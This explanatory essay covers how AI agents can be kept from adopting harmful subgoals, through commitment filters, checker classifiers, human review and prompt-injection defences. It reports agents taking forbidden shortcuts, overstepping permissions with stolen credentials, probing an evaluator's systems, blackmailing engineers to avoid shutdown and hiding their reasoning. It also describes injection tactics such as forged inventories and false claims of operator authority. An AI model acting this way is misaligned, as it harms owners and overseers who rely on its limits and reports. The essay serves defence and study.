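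An agent can sometimes notice that its model is wrong. A switch that works with probability 0.7 has only about a 1 in 400 chance of failing five times in a row, so after five failures the robot should suspect that its model is wrong. This works for events that happen often and do little damage. The storage agent can't use this method to learn that deleting the keys destroys the backups, because the backups would be lost the first time it observed this.

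### Asking a person and taking reversible steps

When the filter is unsure, the agent could ask the operator, who may know things that the agent's model leaves out, such as what the old encryption keys are for. But at the error rates in the table, she would receive 2,093 requests, 95 of them harmful. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take her about 70 hours. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that such requests risk approval fatigue, or careless approval.

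Asking the operator can also let more harm through than blocking does. If she wrongly approves 1 in 20 of the harmful requests, about five more harmful options go ahead, doubling the total. In return, the agent regains most of the 1,998 harmless options. She never sees the original five, because the filter passed them without asking her. She also won't see a request to delete the encryption keys if the agent is confident that deleting them is safe. A rule that certain kinds of action always need her approval, however low the estimated risk, would catch that case, but she would have to choose those kinds in advance.

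The other reply is to prefer steps that the agent can undo. Before deleting any backups, the storage agent could switch off the disks that hold them for 30 days and see whether anything stops working. This can protect customers even when the model is wrong, since nobody has to predict a problem as long as someone notices it in time. The delay means the company pays $3,500 for another month of disks, so the agent gets no saving from this step by Friday. A month may also be too short to reveal a problem with backups, which people need only after something else has failed.

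Some actions, such as sending a customer's data to the wrong person, have no reversible version. Mohammadi proposes estimating the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo each action, keeping a running total, and refusing further actions once the total reaches a limit. Estimating these losses is hard, particularly when one cause could make many actions go wrong together, and Mohammadi considers it the main unsolved problem.

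The agent also has to predict whether a step is reversible. The storage agent might classify deleting the encryption keys as reversible because it can generate new ones, but new keys won't decrypt the old backups. It would be safer to keep a copy of the keys and test that the copy can restore a file before deleting anything.

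## Screening subgoals in language-model agents

So far the storage agent has kept its beliefs, plans and commitments in separate stores, where a program can look them up and compare them. Many agents now in use have no such stores. They consist of a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, and ordinary software that turns some of the model's output into actions. If the storage agent worked this way, the operator would type the savings target and C1 to C3 in English, and the model would write commands for the servers. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that talk of "agentic" AI overlooks decades of research on agent design.

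### Where the commitments are

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, shows how the parts of BDI can map onto an AI agent. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory, which may hold notes on the current task, logs of earlier tasks and searchable documents. Desires correspond to the goals and limits that users and policies set. Intentions correspond to active plans and queued tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as an instruction to delete a file, that the surrounding software carries out. Nowaczyk puts "adoption filters" between desires and intentions to determine when a candidate goal becomes an intention.

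Designers have to build those filters, and the simplest agents have none. In these agents, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, reads the result, and repeats. It may propose deleting backups, evaluate the proposal, and issue the command within a single paragraph of output.

The commitments can also be stored in several places. If the operator puts C1, the backup commitment, in the instructions, the model reads it at every step along with everything else. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that older knowledge-based systems had a "tell" operation, which added a fact to a permanent store, and that language models have no real equivalent. A fact or rule stated in the prompt affects only the current session. Nothing marks C1 as settled, and it stops having any effect if the software drops it when shortening a long transcript.

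Training can build a commitment into the model, so that it doesn't depend on any text staying in context. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. These rules are meant to work like commitments exempt from the override. But retraining is too expensive for most operators who only want to protect their own backups, and it produces a tendency rather than a guarantee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that trained models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

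Finally, C1 can be a rule in outside code that inspects tool calls. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares such a gate with a written rules file, using four coding agents. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate, when present, denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one case it denied the same attempt seven times as the agent tried several credentials, including an administrator token from a backup file. These numbers are small, and none of the comparisons produced a verdict under the study's preset criteria. The repeated attempts still show how an agent can treat a prohibition as an obstacle to work around.

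### When the model screens itself

Suppose the storage agent is a single model with C1 to C3 in its instructions. At each step:

1. The model reads the instructions, the target and the results so far.
2. It writes down one or more ways to save money.
3. It may notice that an idea conflicts with a commitment.
4. It writes a tool call, and the software executes it.

The third step may not happen, or may happen only after the model has started comparing savings. The model weighs the commitment as one consideration among others, as in deliberation, whereas the compatibility filter would have removed the option before any weighing began.

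*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often this goes wrong. It tested ten models on seven routine jobs on simulated computers, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, an agent had to stop a cloud service from running out of budget. It could scale the service down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls, using a colleague's more powerful account, or leaving hidden notes for future sessions. A program then checked the state of the computer to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

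The models ran every job three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs. After two manual corrections, the count of shortcuts was 86, or 5.1 per cent of runs. The table gives the count for each variant, calculated from the total and the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 |
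| As baseline, but the agent is watched | 6 |
| As baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing added | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help with the job | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, and the official procedure is blocked | 37 |

The overall rate mixes different cases. In 18 of the 86 runs, the policy permitted the shortcut. Where the policy clearly forbade it and the official procedure worked, the rate was 17 in 840, or 2 per cent. Where the official procedure was blocked, the rate was nearly 18 per cent. Stressing the importance of the job made no difference. In the storage example, the risk is therefore greater when compression fails than when the operator writes that the target is urgent.

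Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records with a model's help and confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had first tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set the boundary. GLM-5.1 scaled down its service but was 500 credits short, so it took them from another team and added that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 had the same shortfall, reported it, and left the job unfinished.

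Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of shortcut-taking, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcut in 168 runs each. If the runs were independent, the true rate for either of the latter two could still be almost 2 per cent. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. Both measures take little effort, and the second gives the agent a harmless plan to adopt when it can't reach its target.

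A real incident followed the same pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a test of hacking skills that was impossible to solve because of a misconfiguration. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes other harms by recent models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Case studies like these show that a harm can occur, but they don't measure how often it does.

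### Whether the model filters or weighs

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 dilemmas in which a model could preserve its goal only by doing the harm. They tested how one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, resolved them.

First they had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, asking which loss was worse and which act more severe. From the answers they built two scales. The scales ran broadly as one would expect, from short delays and routine disruptions up to life-threatening injury and 100 deaths. Then they put each dilemma to the model as a choice between two answers and measured the probability of each. If *G* is the goal's place on its scale and *H* the harm's place on the other, they fitted the formula

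log-odds of choosing the harm ≈ α + β₁*G* − β₂*H*.

The model was more likely to choose the harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe. The formula explained about 56 per cent of the variation in dilemmas not used to fit it, compared with 23 per cent for goals alone and 30 per cent for harms alone. Estimating a separate effect for each goal and harm raised the figure to 81 per cent.

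If the model filtered out a certain harm, the importance of the goal would not affect whether it did that harm. In this experiment, the goal's importance mattered by roughly the same amount whatever the harm. In this respect the model resembles the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, which gives way once the gain is large enough. But a log-odds shift that turns an even choice into a likely one barely changes a probability that starts near zero, so the model may in practice refuse the worst harms for every goal on the list.

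The way the model had to answer also changed the results. Jaipersaud and Creager turned 94 of the dilemmas into short fictional scenarios. The model chose the harmful option 48 per cent of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74 per cent of the time when it had to issue the action as a tool call. An operator who asks a model what it would do about the backups may therefore get a more reassuring answer than the model's actual commands would justify.

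In another experiment, the model acted as an agent with a mailbox. It took the harmful action in 45 per cent of runs when the prompt stated that this was the only way to preserve the goal, in 25 per cent when it had to work that out, and in under 3 per cent when it also had to find the relevant messages. The last figure overstates the model's safety, because in 84 per cent of those runs it neither did the harm nor refused. Among the runs in which it did one or the other, it did the harm in about one in six. A more capable agent might reach a decision more often, and the overall rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that never found the option.

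### Whether training makes it worse

If the convergence arguments are right, training a model to reach goals could also teach it to seek power or resist oversight. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* for a common training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method rewards a model for answers a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem.

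Sixteen versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training, each answered the same 76 prompts about evading shutdown, self-copying, deception and similar subjects. A second model judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of that kind.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
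| Verifiable rewards, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Verifiable rewards, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early and then fell below where it started. Between the first and last rows, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and 3 began to. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. The early peak is less certain than the later fall, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final model.

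This is evidence against the simple rule that more reward training means more instrumental reasoning. It doesn't show how an agent would behave after training on long tasks in which it could gain money, servers or permissions. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checkable maths and coding problems may not create the open-ended pressure that broader reinforcement learning would. Their test also measures only what a model writes, and the backups in the storage example aren't at risk until the model issues a command.

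### Drifting from the instructions

The model also has to keep respecting its commitments over time. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, measured how far agents departed from their original instructions over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of accumulated text. The agents either met competing goals along the way or first pursued another goal as a means to the assigned one. All of them drifted more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when they faced pressure from their surroundings to change course.

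Newer models resist the pressure better but can inherit drift from weaker agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to this goal under direct pressure, but when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it.

Rao and Georgeff's rules keep an intention in force until a stated condition releases it. A language-model agent has no such rule unless someone builds one, and its history is both a memory and an example to continue. If the storage agent inherits a log in which an earlier agent skipped three nightly backups to save money, C1 is still in the instructions, but the log sets a different example. Restating C1 at every step, as in the rule for prohibitions described earlier, would remind the agent of it. The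 follow-up with the Gemini models suggests that such reminders help but are not reliable.

More persistence isn't always better. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents currently can't hold to a goal over a long period, which limits how well they could sustain a deception.

### When a second model checks each step

A second model can take over the screening. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that works this way, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

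1. The main model proposes a tool call.
2. Software lets some kinds through at once, such as reading files or editing them inside the current project.
3. A second model, the classifier, checks the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. Only if it flags the command does it reason at length and decide again.
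5. If it still objects, the software blocks the command and tells the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. The quick stage blocks too much by design, and the slower stage clears what was wrongly blocked.

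| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary commands | Misses in 52 real cases of overreach | Misses in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the full system would let 17 harmful ones through and wrongly block about 400, while the quick stage alone would let about 7 through and wrongly block about 8,500. Anthropic chose the full system because the quick stage alone would interrupt people constantly. That is a reasonable choice for a coding assistant, but a company with only one copy of its customers' backups might prefer the interruptions.

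In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Such errors concern C2, the commitment to use only the permissions granted. *StepGuard* (2026), which trained another checker of single steps, found similar problems in both false alarms and misses. The false alarms came mainly from giving too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious setting and too little to what the user had authorised. Catching the misses often required connecting intent, permission and consequences across several steps.

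*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) isolates the problem by presenting the same operation in four versions that differ in who authorised what. It also reports a more basic fault in one checker, which gave no valid answer for 67 of the 160 inputs. A designer therefore has to decide whether a missing answer counts as a block.

#### Compared with people

People do badly when asked to screen an agent's commands, which is the obvious alternative to using a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed each command the agent requested while they did coding work. Partway through, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about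 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have reduced the misses to 110. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

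A harder test gave much worse results. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the work on besthub.dev, reports that the test used 128 scenarios about jobs such as restarting services and cleaning up files, and varied how specific the instructions were. The system let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The test concentrates on unclear permission, so its 81 per cent miss rate isn't comparable with the 17 per cent. The published counts imply that a better classifier would not have caught 51 of the 115, because the software had already let them through as routine before they reached the classifier.

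#### Plans or actions

A checker can also review a plan before the agent generates any commands. This could catch harmful combinations of steps, but it may raise more false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested checkers for robots on safe tasks. One of them, Llama Guard, raised false alarms on 18.39 per cent of these tasks at the planning stage and 2.68 per cent at the earlier perception stage.

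The checker in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the original instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The "unrelated" label resembles Bratman's test of relevance, which the compatibility filter doesn't apply. It might catch the storage agent copying its credentials to a second server, a subgoal that conflicts with none of C1 to C3 but has little to do with the bill. It wouldn't catch the agent deleting the backups, because that is relevant to saving money. In both *OSGuard*'s design and auto mode, the agent proposes something else after a block, so the checker has to be right about each new attempt.

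### When a BDI program holds the intentions

In the third design, the language model supplies ideas and a BDI program decides what happens to them. For the storage agent, it could work as follows:

1. The program stores C1 to C3, the agent's beliefs and the plans it has adopted.
2. It asks the model for ways to reduce the bill, each with a list of expected effects.
3. It compares every proposal with the stored plans and commitments, and drops those that conflict.
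4. It weighs the remaining proposals, perhaps with the model's help, and records the one it adopts.
5. It issues only the tool calls that belong to an adopted plan. The model can't issue any.
6. If a step fails, the program's own rules determine whether to reconsider.

Nowaczyk recommends letting generative models draft plans and suggest beliefs, but requiring the architecture to adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. In his example, an agent looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model suggests a cause and a response. A verifier compares these with known faults and policies, and another component simulates the response. The agent may reduce the vehicle's power, a reversible step, only after these checks pass. If any check fails, it takes no action on the vehicle and calls a person. Nowaczyk offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure how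 well it works.

Existing hybrids rarely use the model to screen subgoals. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 works that combine machine learning with BDI or similar agents. Sixty-two concern planning, none concerns generating options as a separate step, and only three concern filtering intentions. One of the three, DECKARD, has a language model break a goal into subgoals and treats whatever the model leaves out as filtered. The other two come from Ichida and colleagues. In the later one, a conversational agent keeps its beliefs, plans and intentions as ordinary sentences, and neural networks select among them. In all three, the filtering happens implicitly inside a network, so a designer can't check which commitment excluded which option.

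Other hybrids keep the reasoning symbolic and use the language model as an interpreter. Agiollo and Omicini describe systems by Frering and colleagues and by Gatti and colleagues in which the model turns a person's words into goals and explains the agent's actions, while a conventional BDI program chooses the plans. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) comes closer to screening, since it gives a language model a formal vocabulary of mental states and tests whether the model can detect contradictions among them.

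No known experiment tests a BDI-style compatibility filter on harmful subgoals, so the evidence for this third design is indirect. The closest system with measured results is *LEANGUARD* (2026), which places formal rules outside the model, written so that the proof checker Lean can verify them, and executes only the tool calls that satisfy them. Its tests used simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. No executed call broke the rules, which the design guarantees and a replay of every episode confirmed. A version that told the agent why a call had failed blocked 104 calls in 65 of 400 episodes.

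Two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, let violations through, mostly because they failed to track what had already happened. Of the 28 violations under ToolSafe, 14 concerned the order of steps and 10 the state of the system. Under Progent, the figures were 23 and 13 out of 41. A typical violation was changing a telephone line before identifying the customer. A BDI program should do well on such cases because it records which steps it has completed.

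An agent can comply perfectly with written rules and still cause harm. A separate judge flagged some episodes even under *LEANGUARD*. Some of *LEANGUARD*'s rules are stricter than the policy they encode, so it can block permitted calls. It compares calls with fixed rules and holds no adopted plans, so it tests only part of what the 1988 filter did.

A full hybrid would satisfy some of the five conditions for exclusion more easily than a lone model does, because the program keeps C1 in force, no override reopens it unless the designer allows one, and every proposal has to pass the filter. Prediction remains difficult, since the model's list of effects can be as incomplete as one written by hand. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about encryption, so its list may well include that deleting the old keys makes the backups unreadable, which a hurried engineer might leave out. Agiollo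 and Omicini warn that purely learned filters tend to make up facts and fail on unfamiliar cases, and they prefer using learning to speed up a symbolic filter. The designer could also have a second model list the effects without showing it which plan the first model ranks highest.

### Subgoals that nobody writes down

All three designs work on text or commands, and a check on written plans can't detect a subgoal that the model never writes down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. This affects more than plan screening because, according to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on auditing them before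 release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

A BDI program doesn't remove the difficulty, because the intentions it stores are those stated in the model's output. Bratman's player of two video games aimed at each target without intending to hit it, and a model's choices can likewise favour an outcome that appears in none of its proposals. Suppose the storage model proposes moving some logs and a folder of settings to a second server, with the lower price as the stated reason. The proposal is relevant and conflicts with no stored plan. If the folder contains the agent's credentials, the move also creates the kind of copy that C4 was meant to forbid, whether or not anything in the model was aiming at that. To apply C4, the program would have to check the folder's contents.

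## When an adversary supplies the inputs

So far, nobody has tried to deceive the storage agent. Its mistakes came from incomplete descriptions, outdated records and bad luck. But an agent that manages servers also reads file names, log entries, price lists and customers' emails written by other people. Someone who wants the backups deleted or access to the servers can write such text to deceive it.

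Prompt injection is text planted in what a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *SPA* (2026) traces the problem to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, ordinary language. It also points out that an attack doesn't need an instruction. An agent can make the payment its user asked for but send it to an account number the attacker supplied.

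### Four ways past the filter

A false belief can make a harmful option look compatible. The filter lets the storage agent delete the customer backups if the agent believes that another complete set exists, and an adversary can create that belief with a forged inventory. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) analyses a real case. A tweet about two explosions appeared on the Associated Press's account, which automated trading agents trusted. They concluded that the US economy was about to decline and started selling, although nobody had told them to sell.

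A false report can also make the agent drop C1, the backup commitment. If the agent is single-minded, a report that the files are already lost is enough. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) lists making an agent think its desires are unachievable as one way to attack a BDI agent. Giving each file its own commitment limits the damage from a failed disk, but it does much less against a false report, because a single message can report all 40,000 files lost.

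An adversary can trigger the override by inflating a payoff. If the threshold is $500 a month and deleting the backups beats the harmless plan by $400 a month, the override is not triggered. But if a forged price notice makes the backup disks appear to cost $700 a month more, the difference rises to $1,100, and C1 goes back to deliberation. Exempting C1 from the override prevents this.

Finally, planted text can falsely report a decision by the operator, such as that she has lifted C1 or wants a copy of the agent's credentials on a second server. Such a message can look like ordinary business correspondence, and *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) found that standard detectors recognise false claims of authority little better than chance. Some injections also aim to change what the agent remembers for later tasks, which would give it a standing commitment chosen by the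 adversary. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) separates these from one-off requests.

### Errors that someone is looking for

The calculations in earlier sections treated errors as chance events. Suppose one message in 10,000 would get a false belief past the agent's checks. If messages arrived at random and the agent read 100 a day, it would meet such a message about once in 100 days. An adversary who can try messages on a copy of the agent will look for one that works and send it first. The same message may work on the agent at every other company that uses it, so running more agents doesn't average out the risk.

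An average error rate therefore puts no limit on the risk, because it covers only the attacks in the test and a determined adversary will use others. *Trident* (2026) reports that tuning attacks against its own defence raised their success rate from 4.1 to 10.0 per cent, on the pessimistic assumption that the user approves every request. A guarantee that holds for every possible input is worth more here than a low measured rate, if it covers the harm in question.

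### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

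In the simplest pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a few prepared commands and never sees the results. In a more permissive pattern, it writes a list of tool calls before reading any data, then carries them out. Planted text can't add a call to the list, but it can still affect a call's arguments. In one case study, an assistant searches and moves files. If its plan allows both, planted text may still influence which files it moves and where.

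Their preferred design for that assistant would also suit the storage agent. A controller sends a separate copy of the model to inspect each file, and each copy may answer only yes or no. If the question is whether a log is a duplicate, a malicious log can cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect the answer for any other file. The agent may still delete a log it should have kept.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes the approach furthest. The storage agent would work like this:

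1. One model reads the operator's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no files, logs or messages. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, such as a file's size.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy, if the operator has written one.

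The first and third steps guarantee that the agent makes only tool calls that the program contains. Even persuasive text in a log file can't introduce a command to delete backups, because the model that chooses the commands never reads the file.

The measured results match. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with instructions planted in the data. In tests that *Trident* reports, 34.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent, and none of 909 succeeded against CaMeL. Under attack, the undefended agent completed 56.9 per cent of its users' tasks and CaMeL completed 46.4 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted all these attacks unaided, CaMeL did not improve security and reduced completed tasks from 86.8 to 50.8 per cent.

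Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested what happens when one agent delegates to others. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without a defence and 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately. In every remaining success, one agent treated a piece of text as data but passed it on inside a request, and the next agent took the whole request as its instructions. A version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack.

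On a benchmark of industrial maintenance jobs, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2 points across the five models and 0.85 points for the two strongest.

CaMeL's guarantee has limits that matter for C1. It holds only if the interpreter tracks every dependency between values, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the present one can miss some. It also protects against outsiders but not against the agent's own plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this explicit by defining an agent that plans first as secure if planted text reveals nothing that a reference agent wouldn't reveal anyway. By analogy, if the storage agent's own program deletes the backups to save $3,500, committing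 to that program in advance only makes the deletion more certain. Someone still has to check the program against C1 before it runs.

### A bold agent in a changing world

An agent that can't revise its plan in response to what it reads is bold in the BDI sense. Bold agents did well in Tileworld when the world changed slowly, and plan-fixing defences do best on tasks whose steps the agent can foresee. Most tasks in AgentDojo are of this kind. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a change of plan, while *Trident*, with a looser definition, counts 20.

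Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life that all require replanning. For example, a website may tell the agent to log in before paying, which the agent couldn't have known when it made its plan. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of four models, while an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53 per cent. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing.

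For the storage agent, boldness has an advantage that these benchmarks don't measure. Language-model agents took forbidden shortcuts most often when the official procedure was blocked and they had to look for another way. If the storage agent follows a fixed plan to compress the old files and finds them locked, it stops. The bill stays too high, but the agent doesn't look to the backups for another way to lower it.

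A planner can recover some flexibility by writing the alternatives in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before seeing the screen, the planner writes a program that specifies what to look for, how to check it and what to do in each case. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62, or 57 per cent, within five. The higher figure assumes someone can tell which attempt worked.

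An adversary regains some influence through branches, because false observations can determine which one the agent follows. If the storage agent's program contains the instruction "if the second backup set is complete, delete the first", a forged inventory is enough to trigger the deletion. The plan-fixing guarantee still holds, since the deletion was already in the program. The operator has to assume that an adversary might choose any branch, and remove those that would be harmful if their conditions were false.

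### Teaching the model to tell data from instructions

The alternative is to let the agent read everything and replan freely, but help it recognise which text to obey. The simplest methods put markers around untrusted text or repeat the user's request after each tool result. In the tests by Li and colleagues, attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time. Markers reduced this to 27.6 per cent and repetition to 31.2 per cent, with no loss of completed tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that markers helped a smaller model even less against attacks that adapted to the defence, reducing their success rate from 32.1 to 28.3 per cent.

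Filters that remove suspicious text before the agent sees it have the opposite problem. One, ProtectAI, let through fewer than 1 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o, but the agent could not complete any tasks because legitimate text contains instructions too. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that asks the agent to enter a confirmation code from its inbox, and counts ignoring all such requests as a failure in itself.

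Training the model works better. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to follow the user rather than the data, completed 53 per cent of tasks under attack in *AgentDyn*'s tests, and 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, the same model completed about 80 per cent of tasks and 1.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, so results on one benchmark are a poor guide to results on another. *SecPO* (2026) trained a newer model, which completed 43 of the 60 replanning tasks both before and after training. In one task, the trained model found that a pair of shoes was rated below the user's minimum, looked for a replacement and bought a better pair within budget.

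These methods keep the agent flexible, but their protection is only measured in tests, and nothing in their design guarantees that the model won't obey an adversary's message. They also concern who is giving orders, so they don't help much when the planted text contains only a false statement.

### Recording where each belief came from

A better defence against false statements is to store each belief with its source. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) describes an agent that, before accepting new information, works out which states of the world the source can be trusted to tell apart, and so may accept only part of a message. The storage agent could trust a disk monitor on whether the disk is full or empty, but not on whether the operator has lifted C1.

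If the agent records the source of each belief, the designer can specify which sources count for which decisions. The belief that a second backup set exists could come from a text file, a customer's email or the backup system's own catalogue. Any of these might be good enough for planning the day's work, but only the catalogue would count when deciding whether a deletion is compatible with C1, so a forged inventory wouldn't permit a deletion even if the agent believed it.

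*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary sandboxing, which grants or denies a whole capability. If an agent is allowed to send email, a sandbox won't stop it from emailing private data, but a check on where the data came from and who will receive it might.

Sources are harder to track once the agent replans. Suppose it reads an untrusted log and decides to look at disk 3. That decision depends on the log, and so does whatever the agent does next. After a few steps, every action is labelled "untrusted" and a strict policy blocks them all. FIDES, a system that labels data this way and hides untrusted values from the planner, completed only 3 to 5 per cent of tasks on a replanning benchmark when it couldn't ask the user for approval.

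*Trident* replaces the label on decisions with a budget. It uses three language models. One plans and never reads untrusted text, one reads untrusted text but can't act, and one writes the rules using only trusted inputs. Ordinary software stands between them. The planner may ask the reader questions whose possible answers form a fixed, finite list, and the software charges for each answer according to how many were possible. A yes or no costs one bit, and a choice among *n* answers costs log₂ *n* bits. Learning whether an action succeeded can cost a bit as well, from a second budget. If the two budgets are β and σ, and everything else stays the same, an adversary who controls all the untrusted text can produce at most

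2^(β + σ)

different courses of action. The proof has passed a computer check.

If the storage agent's planner can learn only whether the compression worked (one bit) and which of four disks is fullest (two bits), planted text can steer it into at most eight courses of action, and the operator could examine them all. Real tasks need many more bits. In tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second. With 24 bits, there are about 17 million possible courses of action, too many to examine. Even one bit is enough to cause harm if one of the permitted courses is harmful. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so the system's good results there came from its other parts, which hide untrusted text, restrict permissions and ask the user.

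### Limiting what the agent may do

Permissions work even when the agent believes something false. If the storage agent has no permission to delete backups, it can't delete them, whatever it has read about a second set. This is the most dependable protection for C1 as long as the agent can't extend its own permissions. But which permissions are useful depends on the task, and in replanning tasks the agent learns what it needs only from the data.

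Progent has a language model write a set of permissions from the user's request and update it as results arrive. It works well on AgentDojo, where it completed 64 per cent of tasks under attack with GPT-4.1 and let through 4.6 per cent of attacks. But the model that updates the permissions also reads the results, so planted text can cause it to widen them. On a benchmark of replanning tasks, with every update approved, between 7.0 and 41.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Progent also had trouble with larger sets of tools, completing at most a quarter of the 60 tasks by Li and colleagues.

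In *Trident*, no model can widen the permissions in response to what the agent reads. An administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task and that neither the agent nor its user can change. Before the agent reads anything, the rule-writing model narrows this policy for the task. The rules may contain blanks for the agent to fill in later, but only from sources the administrator has named.

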